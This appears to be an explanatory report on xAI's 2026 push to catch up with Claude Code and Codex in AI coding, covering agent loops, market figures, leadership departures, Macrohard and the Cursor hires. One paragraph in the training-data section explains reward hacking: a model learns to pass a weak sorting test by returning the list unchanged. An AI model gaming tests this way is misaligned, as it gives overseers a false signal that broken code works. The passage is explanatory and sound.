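# xAI's push to catch up in AI coding and its hires from Cursor

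## AI coding tools and xAI's position at the start of 2026

xAI is the artificial intelligence lab that Elon Musk founded in March 2023. It makes the Grok language models. In March 2026 Musk said that Grok was behind two rivals at programming, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and that it should catch up by the middle of the year. The lab hired two product engineering leaders from Cursor, a company with a popular AI code editor, and by August xAI's parent company had bought Cursor outright for $60 billion in stock.

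xAI's parent is SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which acquired it on February 2, 2026 in an all-stock deal that valued the lab at $250 billion. The lab changed its name to SpaceXAI in July and to SpaceXSI in October (SI stands for "super intelligence"). It was still called xAI when these events began.

### How a coding agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. To fix a broken program with its help, a person has to paste in the code, copy the suggested fix back into the right file, run the program and return with the next error message. A coding agent does these steps itself. It works in a loop, reading the codebase (the files that make up a software project), editing files, running commands and checking the results.

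Anthropic's developer documentation gives a small example of a coding agent at work. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, a file of login code. Tests are short programs that check whether other code behaves as intended. The software around the model sends it the user's request, along with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request to run the tests. The software runs them, three fail, and it sends the error output back to the model. The model then requests the contents of auth.ts and its test file. Next, it returns an edit to auth.ts and a request to run the tests again, and this time all three pass. The model then writes a one-line message to the user, and the loop ends because the message doesn't request another tool.

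In this example the user named the file. With a vaguer request, such as "fix the authentication bug", the agent must first find the code. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code describes the agent searching the project and reading several files before it edits anything. The first edit may also fail its tests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that OpenAI's software appends each result to the text the model has already received and queries the model again, so the model has the new error message for its next attempt. A hard bug can take dozens of these passes. Developers can cap the number of passes to limit the bill, but a cap of two would have stopped the auth.ts repair just before the edit.

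Thibault Sottiaux, who runs Codex at OpenAI, said that "the agent is composed of the model, and then the harness" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*). The model supplies the judgement about what an error means, which file to open and what to change. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, supplies its context and runs the loop. A weak model will make bad edits in any harness. A poor harness also makes a good model perform worse, but this is harder to see.

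One is the amount of computation. Codex sends the whole conversation to the model again on every pass. If each pass adds one unit of text, the conversation is ten units long after ten passes, but the harness has sent 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of passes. Prompt caching avoids most of the repeated work by letting the provider reuse its earlier computation on unchanged text, so computation grows in proportion to the conversation's length. This works only if the old text exactly matches the start of the new text. Bolin describes a bug in which Codex listed some external tools in a varying order, which changed the start of the text and prevented the provider from reusing its earlier work. Every affected job needed more computation, although the model had not become worse.

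The other mechanism is forgetting. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once (tokens are the fragments of text or code that models read and write, and the unit by which their use is priced). When a long job approaches that limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that instructions from early in the conversation can be lost at this point, so an agent can break a rule that its user stated plainly an hour before. Anthropic advises users to put lasting rules in a separate file, which the harness includes with every request.

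Users are a third influence on quality because they find faults like these when they use the tool on real projects. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), some of Codex's methods for managing context and caching began as bugs that users reported. xAI similarly wrote in August 2025 that public benchmarks, which compare models on fixed sets of tasks, miss much of everyday software engineering. It therefore had experienced developers rate its coding model on ordinary work. Both accounts come from the companies that make the tools, and although they show that feedback changed the tools, they do not establish how much it improved them.

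### Claude Code, Codex and Cursor

Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025 and to the general public that May. It runs on Anthropic's Claude models and began as a terminal tool, which people use by typing commands in a text window. It is now also available as a desktop app, on the web and through extensions for code editors, all using the same underlying loop. Developers adopted it slowly at first. Garfinkle (2026), in *Cursor's crossroads*, dates the surge in adoption to May 2025, when Anthropic released two stronger models, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

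Codex is OpenAI's family of agents: a terminal tool released in April 2025, a cloud version, an extension for Microsoft's VS Code editor and a desktop app. OpenAI publishes the terminal tool's code. The tool uses OpenAI's models by default, but users can connect it to other companies' models that accept the same request format. Kahn reports that Codex's weekly users more than tripled after OpenAI launched GPT-5.3 Codex in early February 2026, reaching over 1.6 million by the start of March.

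Cursor is older than both and came from a startup. Four students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded the company, Anysphere, in 2022 and released the editor in March 2023; most people call the company Cursor as well. The product is a full graphical editor, a modified version of VS Code, as SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, Google back $2.3B round for AI code editor startup Cursor* (2025) notes. Its first attraction was code completion: it predicted how a programmer would finish a line, and the programmer accepted or rejected the guess. Cursor lets its users choose among models from several suppliers, OpenAI and Anthropic among them. It added agent features in 2024 and has trained a model of its own, Composer, since 2025. (SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build on November 30, 2026.)

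By early 2026 people in the industry were arguing over whether programmers still needed an editor at all. A startup called Valon decided in February to stop using Cursor, and people posted on social media that the product was dead. Zach Lloyd, who heads a competing company, Warp, told Garfinkle that Cursor was alive but that "The IDE is dead", an IDE being an editor with a programmer's other tools built in. Cursor's president, Oskar Schulz, partly agreed. He accepted that the editor was the wrong form when machines write most of the code, and added that 95% of Cursor's users already used its agents. The six developers and founders whom Garfinkle interviewed all used a mix of Cursor, Claude Code, Codex and other tools. Six people is a small sample, but Cursor's sales were still growing fast, which fits their account better than the claims that Cursor was dead.

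Cursor's costs were the more serious weakness. It bought access to Claude at close to retail prices, while Anthropic sold a rival product built on the same models and paid only what they cost to run. Anthropic could therefore set prices too low for Cursor to reasonably match. One of Cursor's own backers told Garfinkle that "burning $1 to make 90 cents isn't a business". Cursor developed Composer to end this dependence, but training competitive models is very expensive, and few firms outside OpenAI and Anthropic employ people who can do it.

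### The money in coding

Companies that had spent heavily on AI were looking for a return, and programming was the first kind of work in which they could measure one. Anthropic (2026) announced on February 12 that Claude Code's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $2.5 billion, more than double its level at the beginning of January. Anthropic's total annualised revenue was $14 billion, so Claude Code brought in about 18% of it less than a year after its general release. Business customers accounted for more than half of Claude Code's revenue.

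Cursor's annualised revenue was $500 million in May 2025. In November, Cursor (2025) announced that it had passed $1 billion in annualised revenue and had raised funding at a valuation of $29.3 billion. Two investors told Garfinkle that annualised revenue passed $2 billion in February 2026, but this figure is less reliable than the others because the investors have a stake in the company's reputation. OpenAI reported that, besides the rise in weekly users, the number of tokens Codex processed each week had grown fivefold since the February model.

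The market for AI coding tools was outgrowing forecasts. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain*, cites an estimate of $7.65 billion for the market in 2025 and a projection of $22.2 billion by 2030, which implies growth of about 24% a year. One of the leading products had just doubled its sales in six weeks, and Claude Code and Cursor together already had annualised revenue of more than $4.5 billion. Annualised figures can overstate a fast-growing product's revenue because they assume the latest month's sales will continue for a year, but in this case growth continued. Quartz (2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue, across all its products, at $47 billion in May, against roughly $10 billion for the whole of 2025.

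The leading labs also saw coding as a way into other office work. Sottiaux told Kahn that very little in Codex is specific to programming, because an agent that can write and run code can also work through spreadsheets or build a financial model from scattered documents. Anthropic had already released Claude Cowork, which applies the methods of Claude Code to such tasks. Business spending on AI could also shift quickly, judging by invoices that pass through Ramp, a company that makes expense-management software. In the year to February 2026, Anthropic's share of these firms' spending on AI chatbots rose from just over 10% to more than 60%, while OpenAI's fell from almost 90% to about 35%. Ramp's figures do not separate coding from other uses, so it is unclear whether Claude Code caused the change. Still, a lead in this market could disappear within a year, which was encouraging for a latecomer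 but also made waiting risky.

### What xAI brought to the contest

xAI had a line of general models. The first Grok appeared in November 2023 as a chatbot inside X, Musk's social network, and Grok 4 followed in July 2025. It also had a very large amount of computing power. Its main data centre, Colossus, stands in Memphis, Tennessee, and at the end of December 2025 xAI bought a third building there to raise its capacity to nearly 2 gigawatts. When Musk explained the merger with SpaceX, the reason was computing again, this time in the form of data centres in orbit.

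The Decoder, drawing on SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing, reports that more than half of the group's $20.74 billion of capital spending in 2025 went to AI, and that the AI division's losses grew from $1.56 billion in 2024 to $6.36 billion in 2025. The same filing disclosed that Anthropic, xAI's rival and the maker of Claude Code, had agreed to rent data centre capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, or about $15 billion a year, through May 2029. Since the group had capacity to rent out, a shortage of chips is unlikely to explain why xAI was behind in coding.

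xAI's one specialised product for programmers was Grok Code Fast 1, a small model released on August 28, 2025. The launch announcement, *Grok Code Fast 1* (2025), explains that xAI built the model for speed because its engineers used coding agents heavily and found the repeated rounds of reasoning and tool calls frustratingly slow. They designed a new architecture and trained the model first on text rich in code, then on examples from real programming tasks, including pull requests, which are changes that programmers submit for others to review. Using its own harness, xAI measured a score of 70.8% on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software.

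The model's pricing suited tools that call it repeatedly with much of the same input. xAI charged $0.20 per million input tokens, $0.02 per million cached input tokens, and $1.50 per million output tokens. It reported that its partners' tools regularly had cache hit rates above 90%. At a 90% hit rate, a million input tokens cost just under 4 cents, compared with 20 cents without caching. One early user, who built a prototype game with the model in less than a day, found it worked best on small, focused tasks, with the larger plan broken into phases beforehand.

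That user was working in Cursor. xAI had no coding agent of its own to sell, so it offered the model free for a limited time through other companies' products, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Windsurf. A week before the launch, it had quietly released the model under the code name "sonic", then released several revised versions in response to programmers' public comments. xAI therefore learned from users indirectly, and they used the model in harnesses that other companies owned. Cursor had the opposite problem, because it owned an editor that professional programmers used every day but bought access to most of its models from companies that were trying to win those programmers over.

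xAI's later general models took up the specialism. Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models*, a catalogue of the versions that Google offers to its own customers, lists Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 as built for coding and knowledge work. In early 2026 those were still to come, and the lab was in the middle of a reorganisation that divided its staff into four development teams. Its own terminal tool, Grok Build, reached its first subscribers in May, as an early beta on a plan that cost $300 a month. By then, as CIO Dive pointed out, Claude Code and Codex had each been on the market for more than a year.

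## What Musk said was wrong in March 2026, and the mid-year target

At a company-wide meeting in February, Musk told staff that Grok Code, xAI's line of coding models, would be "state-of-the-art in two to three months", according to the transcript *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets* (2026). Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) dates the meeting to February 11, which put his target between mid-April and mid-May. He compared coding with Imagine, xAI's image and video generator. He said xAI had been very weak in that field six months earlier, and that its users now made more images and videos than those of all its competitors combined. He promised to do the same with coding.

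Later that month he posted a more detailed forecast on X. Mordi, of the website Aigazine, quotes it as "Close to Claude by April, roughly equal by May", and potentially ahead by June, when xAI's newer computing cluster, Colossus 2, would be at full capacity. Replicant Report's *Capability Convergence* (2026) gives the same three dates. Both sites are minor, but the June date is close to the one Musk gave in public a few weeks later.

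### The week of March 9

On Wednesday, March 11, Musk arrived late for a conversation with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis at an event that TeamDay's summary of the talk, *Elon Musk*, identifies as the Abundance Summit. Musk said he had come straight from "a giant sort of all-hands on coding", which had gone through everything xAI needed to do to overtake its competitors. He also admitted that "Grok is currently behind in coding". Tangermann cites Business Insider for both remarks in *Elon Musk Orders Sweeping Layoffs as xAI Fails to Catch Up*. The Information reports that Musk predicted in the same conversation that xAI would "catch up and exceed our competitors" at programming by mid-2026.

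On Thursday Musk posted on X that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). He added that Tesla had once gone through something similar, Quiroz-Gutierrez notes. The quotes describe the whole company and do not mention coding. News of the two hires from Cursor came the same day, as did the departure of Guodong Zhang, a co-founder who ran Imagine.

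On Friday, the Financial Times linked the rebuilding to the coding products. Babu (2026) summarises the newspaper's account for Reuters in *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports*. Musk was cutting more jobs because the coding division had disappointed him, and managers from SpaceX and Tesla were reviewing employees' work. Two people familiar with the decision said Zhang had told colleagues he was leaving after taking the blame for problems with the coding product. SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters. Musk posted an apology that day to good candidates whom xAI had turned down over the years.

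The forecaster Peter Wildeford estimated that xAI was about seven months behind Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. By Saturday, Musk had replied that xAI would "catch up this year", as Teslarati reports. He was referring to AI in general, so the reply did not formally replace the mid-year coding target, but it allowed six more months.

Musk said publicly that Grok was behind, that he had built the company badly and that he expected to be ahead by the summer. He did not explain in these remarks why Grok was worse at coding. The explanations come mostly from employees and others who spoke to newspapers anonymously.

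### Poor training data

According to a summary of the Financial Times' account by Hwang, a reporter for Digital Today, the visiting managers paid particular attention to the quality of the data xAI used to train its model. The newspaper's sources named data quality as a key reason xAI's coding products trailed Claude Code and Codex.

Bad data can harm a coding model at two stages. A developer first trains a base model to predict text and code, and if many of the examples are broken or badly written, the model learns to produce more like them. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards attempts that score well, for example by passing tests. A careless test can reward code that doesn't work. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list, but the only test uses a list already in order. A model that returns the list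 unchanged will pass, and training will make it more likely to do so again. Agents also need examples of the steps between a request and a finished repair, such as which file to open after a test fails, and published code seldom includes them.

Some of the evidence for the data explanation is on the record. At the February meeting, a manager called Diego said that "very high quality evals and training data" would be one of the main bottlenecks of the coming year (evals are the tests a lab uses to measure its models). He was evidently Diego Pasini, who led the team of human experts that helps to train Grok. But his examples were medicine, finance and law, and he did not mention programming. Stronger support came in August, when xAI credited the gains of its Grok 4.6 model to better engineering data, a longer supplementary training run and more reinforcement learning, according to 9to5Mac.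 Its staff had called the data poor in March. xAI did not say how much each of the three changes contributed.

xAI also seems to have lacked good coding data of its own. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*, published in June, describes months of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The article summarises an investigation by The Information, which spoke to six people involved in the work. Claude's outputs would have given xAI worked examples from a model that was better at coding, but they also left xAI dependent on a competitor that wanted to deny it access.

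In February, one of the people leading xAI's coding work had given a different explanation, telling the meeting that the main limiting factor was probably computing power and energy. Musk likewise tied overtaking Claude to Colossus 2 in his forecast on X. SpaceX's later rental deal with Anthropic makes this explanation less convincing. More computing power lets a lab train on more data or for longer, but it does not correct a test that rewards the wrong answer.

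### A model built for speed

A second explanation is that xAI built its coding model for speed at the expense of reasoning. This claim is sometimes attributed to the Financial Times, but it does not appear in the accounts of the newspaper's report by Babu, Hwang or Tangermann, or in The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again*. They mention training data, staff turnover and weak benchmark results.

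xAI did emphasize speed, though, as the design of Grok Code Fast 1 had shown. Hwang reports that xAI assigned the two new hires from Cursor to improve that product.

Such a design could hurt performance on long jobs because errors compound. Suppose a repair takes 20 decisions and one wrong decision ruins it. A model that gets each decision right 99% of the time will finish about 82% of these jobs, while one that is right 95% of the time will finish only 36%. Real agents do better than this because they can run tests and correct some of their mistakes, and a fast model can make more attempts in the same time. But extra attempts help little if the model has misunderstood the fault and keeps editing the wrong file. The trade-off may therefore have hurt xAI most on long jobs, which are the main purpose of coding agents. No source gives a measurement of how much of the lag came from this choice.

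### Engineers who preferred other tools

The third explanation, that engineers at Musk's own companies were using rival products, has better evidence. In April, Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported that some SpaceX engineers had been slow to adopt Grok for technical work because other tools were more effective, and that some people at xAI were using alternatives such as Claude to write code. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, but the habit they described was already known from an episode in January.

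xAI's developers had been using Claude inside Cursor until Anthropic cut them off. The co-founder Tony Wu wrote to his team that they would "get a hit on productivity", but that the loss "rly pushes us to develop our own coding product / models". Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI's access to its models for coding* cites the technology reporter Kylie Robison as its source for the email. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* says that AI labs commonly refuse to let other labs use their models, and that it is odder for a leading lab to want a rival's model for its daily work. According to The Decoder, xAI engineers kept using Claude after the ban through personal accounts and an intermediary service, Blackbox AI.

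A lab's own programmers are its most convenient testers. They use the tool for hours on a large codebase they know well, and when it fails they can show the failure to the colleague who can fix it. If they work in Claude instead, the lab loses those reports. xAI had no coding agent on sale, so it had few other ways to get them.

Bloomberg's sources said that the engineers avoided Grok because it was less effective, so the lag came first, but their avoidance could then have prolonged it. Some staff did use xAI's models. One engineer told the February meeting that his team worked every day with models that ran xAI's command-line tool, and another described Grok Code running for hours to check changes to the training system. Both spoke at an event meant partly to attract recruits. Their accounts are compatible with Bloomberg's, which concerned only some employees.

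### What xAI could fix by the summer

xAI had just under sixteen weeks from the conference to the end of June. If it was seven months behind, as Wildeford estimated, and its rivals kept advancing, it had to make about ten and a half months of progress in three and a half months to catch up, or roughly three times its rivals' pace. Musk's looser deadline, the end of the year, would have required about 1.7 times their pace. Wildeford's estimate covers AI models in general, so the gap in coding may have been larger or smaller.

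Speed was probably the easiest of the three problems to address, because it was a design choice. Musk had told the February meeting that the forthcoming Grok 4.2 was the small version of a new model and that medium and large versions would follow. xAI could train those larger versions for coding.

The data would take longer to fix. A lab can write better tasks and tests in a few weeks and use them to train an existing model further, but correcting faults in the base model may mean training a new one. xAI was badly placed to do that. The Decoder reports that the team responsible for pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, shrank to fewer than five people, and that four leaders of Grok Code left within months. One employee also accidentally deleted critical training data, which set work back two to three weeks. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team*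 (2026) reports that on June 8, with three weeks of the half-year left, xAI replaced Pasini as head of the human data team with an engineer from SpaceX's satellite internet service.

xAI couldn't get feedback from outside users until it had a coding agent for them to use. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026) dates Grok Build's launch to May 14, which left less than seven weeks before mid-year for users to find its faults and for xAI to fix them. The two hires knew what programmers had complained about at Cursor, but xAI still needed users of its own.

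xAI's trouble may also have extended beyond coding. Electrek's *Musk admits xAI 'not built right'* (2026), a sharply critical article, points to results on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, where xAI trailed Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on both performance and cost. Puzzles are a poor guide to software engineering. Still, a lab whose general models are weaker starts its coding work from a weaker base, and four months of attention to coding would not necessarily change that.

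### Three meanings of "catch up"

In his quoted remarks at the conference, Musk did not name a rival product or a test for judging whether xAI had caught up. The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"* lists Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the companies ahead of Grok in coding, while the Financial Times made its comparison with Claude Code and Codex.

The most literal reading of the target is the best score on coding benchmarks. That fits the word "exceed" and the term "state-of-the-art", which AI researchers normally use for the top result on a test. It also fits The Next Web's report that the xAI staff cited by the Financial Times were worried about Grok's benchmark results. But the winner can change with the benchmark and with the harness around the model, and a rival can raise the top score with its next release. Musk himself said in February that common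 internet evals were not a real indicator of usefulness.

A more lenient reading of the target is equal quality at a lower cost. Musk moved towards that on July 8, when xAI released Grok 4.5 and he called it "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) points out that Opus had until recently been Anthropic's top family of models, and that xAI did not claim to beat its competitors' largest and newest ones. A cheaper model of nearly the same quality is valuable to a business that pays for millions of tokens a day. But it is less than Musk promised in March, and the day after the launch Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026) quoted him calling Anthropic "obviously currently the leader in AI". Price could matter more in future, though. In his February post on X, Musk predicted that the leading coding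 models would make mistakes so rarely that they would be hard to tell apart. Buyers would then have little reason to pay extra for the top score.

The last way to read the target is in terms of use by developers. This is the closest to Musk's standard in February, when he said the only eval that really mattered was whether human experts found Grok extremely useful and its results correct. Developer use also brings in the revenue. By this measure the mid-year target was close to impossible from the start, because large numbers of programmers were already using Claude Code and Codex in March, and xAI had no agent to offer them until mid-May.

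## Staff cuts and the projects they hit: Macrohard and Grok Imagine

By the time Grok Build reached its first users in May 2026, all eleven of Musk's co-founders had left xAI. More than 50 other researchers and engineers had left since February. Some resigned, while others were laid off or fired for what managers considered poor work. Most of these departures came while the lab was meant to be catching up in coding.

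### Four teams in February

Tony Wu, the co-founder who led xAI's reasoning team, announced on February 10 that he was leaving. Jimmy Ba resigned within a day, reportedly amid tensions over demands to improve the models, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). Ba, one of the lab's best-known researchers, had co-written the 2014 paper on Adam, a method for training neural networks. The paper has been cited more than 95,000 times.

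Musk presented a new structure to staff on February 11. Reuters' *Musk reorganizes xAI after SpaceX merger and ahead of blockbuster IPO* (2026) lists its four areas and their heads. Aman Madaan was to lead Grok's main model and voice features, and Manuel Kroiss the coding models and machine-learning infrastructure. Guodong Zhang took Imagine, the image and video generator, and Toby Pohlen took Macrohard, a project to automate the work of whole companies. Kroiss, Zhang and Pohlen were co-founders. Executives described coding as a priority, although Musk also told staff that people might not bother with coding by the end of the year, because AI would create the binary (the file a computer runs) directly.

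Musk wrote on X that the reorganisation had "unfortunately required parting ways with some people", in a post that Dataconomy reproduces. He did not say how many people or name them. Wu and Ba said they had resigned, and several other employees announced that week that they were leaving, some to start companies.

Pohlen left next, after running Macrohard for about two weeks. *Elon Musk's xAI Loses Half Its Founders As Toby Pohlen Steps Down* (Sen, 2026) reports that he announced his departure on February 26, thanking Musk and saying he would take time to rest.

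### The staff review and the last co-founders

In March, the managers whom Musk had brought in from SpaceX and Tesla dismissed several employees whose work they judged inadequate, according to Babu's summary of the Financial Times. The newspaper also described a new wave of job cuts, but the summary gives no number more exact than "several".

Zihang Dai, another co-founder, left early in the week of March 9, and Zhang announced his exit that Thursday. Curry (2026) calls both departures resignations in *Elon Musk Rebuilding xAI Amid High Employee Turnover, Founder Departures*, whereas Reuters reported in its headline that Musk ousted them. Zhang's departure had elements of both, because Musk had relieved him of his main duties before he announced it. Musk also blamed him for the coding product, which is odd because the February plan had given coding to Kroiss. Zhang may have been responsible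 for it before then.

Kroiss, who was named head of coding in February, told people in March that he was leaving too. Ross Nordeen, a former manager in Tesla's driver-assistance division and the last remaining co-founder besides Musk, left on March 27.

News reports disagree on how many co-founders xAI had. Gizmodo's *Ahead of the SpaceX IPO, xAI Has Now Shed All 11* gives the clearest count, twelve with Musk and eleven without him. Reuters reported in February that half of the twelve remained, which is correct if Musk is one of the six. Electrek wrote in March that ten of the twelve had left, but its article names only nine. Of the eleven, four had left before February 10 and the other seven left in the next 45 days.

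### A president from Starlink, and more exits

On April 10, Michael Nicolls, a senior vice president at SpaceX who worked on its Starlink satellite internet service, became xAI's president. The lab's chief financial officer, Anthony Armstrong, left the same month (Wayt, 2026, *SpaceX and xAI*). In February, Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) had listed an earlier finance chief, the general counsel and the head of product engineering among the past year's departures.

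xAI had cut "dozens" of employees since January, according to AllMind's *XAI Reorganizes Its Engineering Team Ahead of SpaceX IPO*, a short market summary that names Grok Imagine and Macrohard among the teams affected. It also mentions an internal memo that described training performance as "embarrassingly low". In May xAI laid off about ten more people and restructured the Grok team again.

The Information published the broadest count in May, reporting that more than 50 researchers and engineers working on Grok models had left since SpaceX bought the lab. The count excludes the co-founders and combines layoffs, firings and voluntary departures, so it doesn't show how many people xAI pushed out. Citing the same report, Ashraf (2026) adds in *SpaceX Faces Talent Drain As 50+ xAI Staff Reportedly Exit For Meta* that xAI had about 200 researchers in late 2025. Fifty departures is a small loss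 for a company that employed more than 1,200 people but a large one for a research staff of about 200, even if some of the 50 were engineers not counted in the 200.

### Macrohard

Musk announced Macrohard, whose name is a joke about Microsoft, in August 2025. The plan was to simulate a software company, with AI agents doing the employees' work. A software company suits this because its staff do nearly all their work on computers. Pohlen wanted to go further, telling the February meeting that there "should be rocket engines fully designed by AI", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Unveils xAI Overhaul, Lunar AI Ambitions*.

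A coding agent can do most of its work through text, by opening files and running commands. Many office programs offer no convenient way to do that, so an agent has to use them as a person would, with the screen, mouse and keyboard. Developers commonly build such agents around screenshots. The model receives a still image, chooses where to click or what to type, and then receives another image showing the result. To export a report from an accounting program, the agent may need one screenshot to find the right menu, another to find the export button and a third to check that the program saved the file. This is slow if a large model has to study every image, and the agent can miss anything that appears and disappears between screenshots.

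Seven months after the announcement, Business Insider reported that the project had stalled. *Elon Musk's plan to simulate Microsoft crumbles*, which summarises that report, says that leaders had left and that xAI had stopped hiring for the project and paused a data project with 600 contractors. Over 20 of Macrohard's engineers had left the lab or joined other teams. Agents of this kind need examples of people using software, so pausing the data project may have hurt as much as losing the engineers.

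Musk answered within hours, posting on March 11 that Macrohard, or "Digital Optimus", was a joint project of xAI and Tesla. Tesla had been building its own computer-operating agent under the name Digital Optimus, after its humanoid robot. Knobloch explains in *Macrohard* that the Tesla team preferred continuous video to separate screenshots, much as the company's driver-assistance system steers by video from a car's cameras.

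The joint design divides the work between two models. Tesla's model processes the last five seconds of screen video, along with mouse and keyboard actions, and reacts immediately. Grok does the slower reasoning and directs Tesla's model. In the accounting example, Grok would identify the need for an export, and Tesla's model would move the pointer, open the menu and handle a dialogue box that appeared. Electrek's *Musk confirms xAI-Tesla joint 'Digital Optimus' project* (2026) reports that Tesla's model was to run on the company's AI4 chip, which Musk priced at $650, so that the system would need less time on xAI's expensive Nvidia hardware. He said the system could in principle "emulate the function of entire companies", but he was describing a plan and gave no test results. Gizmodo found the description hard to parse and guessed that he meant a more competent version of OpenClaw, an existing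 agent platform.

Business Insider and Musk seem to have been describing the same event. Knobloch writes that employees had heard some of Macrohard's work and computing capacity would go to Tesla's Autopilot team. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, took over restarting the project. Macrohard had therefore stalled at xAI, but some of it continued under Tesla's management.

The arrangement was awkward for Musk. He presented it as part of the agreement under which Tesla invested $2 billion in xAI in January, but in September 2024 he had written that Tesla had no need to license anything from xAI. Tesla shareholders have been suing him since June 2024, alleging that he diverted Tesla's AI staff and chips to xAI. Electrek, which is hostile to the deal, argues that a joint product undermines his defence that the two companies do different things.

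### Grok Imagine

Imagine was doing better than Macrohard. Many people were using it, and in February Musk had held it up as the example for the coding team to follow. By xAI's own count, it had produced six times as many images as Nano Banana, Google's popular image generator.

From December 2025, users used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children, which led to lawsuits and investigations by regulators in several countries. The Next Web judged that the damage to xAI's reputation had made it harder to sell Grok to businesses. This also affected the coding effort, since businesses are the main customers for coding agents such as Claude Code.

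The team's head, Zhang, left in March. Bloomberg reported that Haotian Liu, who had worked closely with him, left at about the same time. Imagine was also among the teams that xAI had cut since January, though the product continued. AllMind gives no separate figure for the Imagine cuts, and its summary is weak evidence of how deep they went.

### Was the turnover planned?

Musk explained the departures at the February meeting by saying that xAI had "reached a certain scale" and that some people suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones. Young companies often replace their first managers, and Musk confirmed in a post that week that he had chosen to remove some staff.

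But Musk had put co-founders in charge of three of the four new areas, and all three co-founders were gone by the end of March. If he thought that Pohlen, Zhang and Kroiss belonged to xAI's early stage, he had no reason to have them lead the next one. His later admission that xAI was "not built right" and the apology to rejected applicants are also hard to reconcile with the claim that the company had simply grown. Babu reports that recruiters went back to some of those applicants with job offers, often on better terms, while the cuts were still going on.

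The Financial Times' sources said researchers kept leaving because Musk's "extremely hardcore" demands had burned them out or because rivals had offered them more. Staff complained that the upheaval was hurting morale and holding the lab back. Curry also cites the requirement to work in the office. Musk partly conceded the point about workload in February, when he told potential recruits that xAI was "not an easy place to work" and that "It's a grind".

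In *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026), two former employees described the management in more detail. One said that leaders disagreed over which features to build, that infighting sometimes stopped progress, and that many release decisions took place in a company-wide group chat that included Musk. The other said, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants". Both thought the lab was only ever catching up. The second said that xAI would not try anything new and could not beat OpenAI by repeating what OpenAI had done a year earlier. Both were anonymous, and former employees may be inclined to think badly of a company they have left, but they spoke in February, before Musk publicly admitted that Grok was behind in coding.

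Money probably played a part too. The merger turned employees' stakes in xAI into shares in a much larger company, which Field points out gave some of them the means to fund their own ideas. Vahid Kazemi, a former employee, wrote that all AI labs were building the same thing, that it was boring, and that he was starting something new. People like him fit Musk's description of staff who prefer an early-stage company.

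Many of the other departures do not fit that explanation. Ashraf reports that, of those who left after the merger, Meta hired at least 11 and Thinking Machines Lab, a younger AI company, hired at least seven. Meta is far bigger than xAI, so people who moved there were almost certainly not looking for a start-up. Competitors were also willing to pay a lot for them, which suggests that xAI was losing good researchers as well as those its managers had judged inadequate. Musk did plan some of the cuts, but the insiders' account explains more of the departures.

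### Where the people and computers went

Cutting other projects could have helped the coding effort if xAI had moved their engineers and computers to it. The February structure made this possible by making coding a separate area with its own head. Macrohard's engineers also had relevant experience, because they had been building agents that carry out long tasks and check the results, as a coding agent must. Business Insider reported that some of them moved to other teams. The summaries of its report do not name those teams, but a few of the engineers may well have gone to coding.

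The only reported transfer of computing capacity went to Tesla. The lab may not have needed Macrohard's share, because SpaceX had enough capacity by May to rent a large amount to Anthropic. Elluswamy, the best-qualified AI manager known to have come from Musk's other companies, was assigned to Macrohard rather than to coding.

Kroiss left the coding team in March, and a leader of the coding work left in early May, days before Grok Build came out. The heads of the teams for Grok's voice features and for world models, which learn to predict how a scene will change, left at about the same time. xAI hired the two product leaders from Cursor in the week that it lost Dai and Zhang, but the new hires' experience was in building an editor, while most of the people leaving had trained models.

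## The hiring of Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg from Cursor

The Information reported on March 12, 2026 that xAI was hiring Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, who together ran product engineering at Cursor. Its source, a person with direct knowledge of the move, said both would report to Musk. The two confirmed the news that day on X, where Musk welcomed them. He made his remark about rebuilding xAI about an hour and a half later, in a reply to another user.

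Their announcements focused more on SpaceX and the future of software than on catching up to Claude Code. Milich's opened with reusable rockets, humanoid robots and data centres in space. He recalled interning at SpaceX almost ten years earlier, where he worked on the crew displays for Dragon 2, its capsule for astronauts. Ginsberg wrote that software was "changing fundamentally" and that people could increasingly shape the tools they use. SpaceX was preparing for a stock market listing, which made its shares an attractive form of pay, but the terms of the two contracts are not public.

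### From Skiff to Cursor

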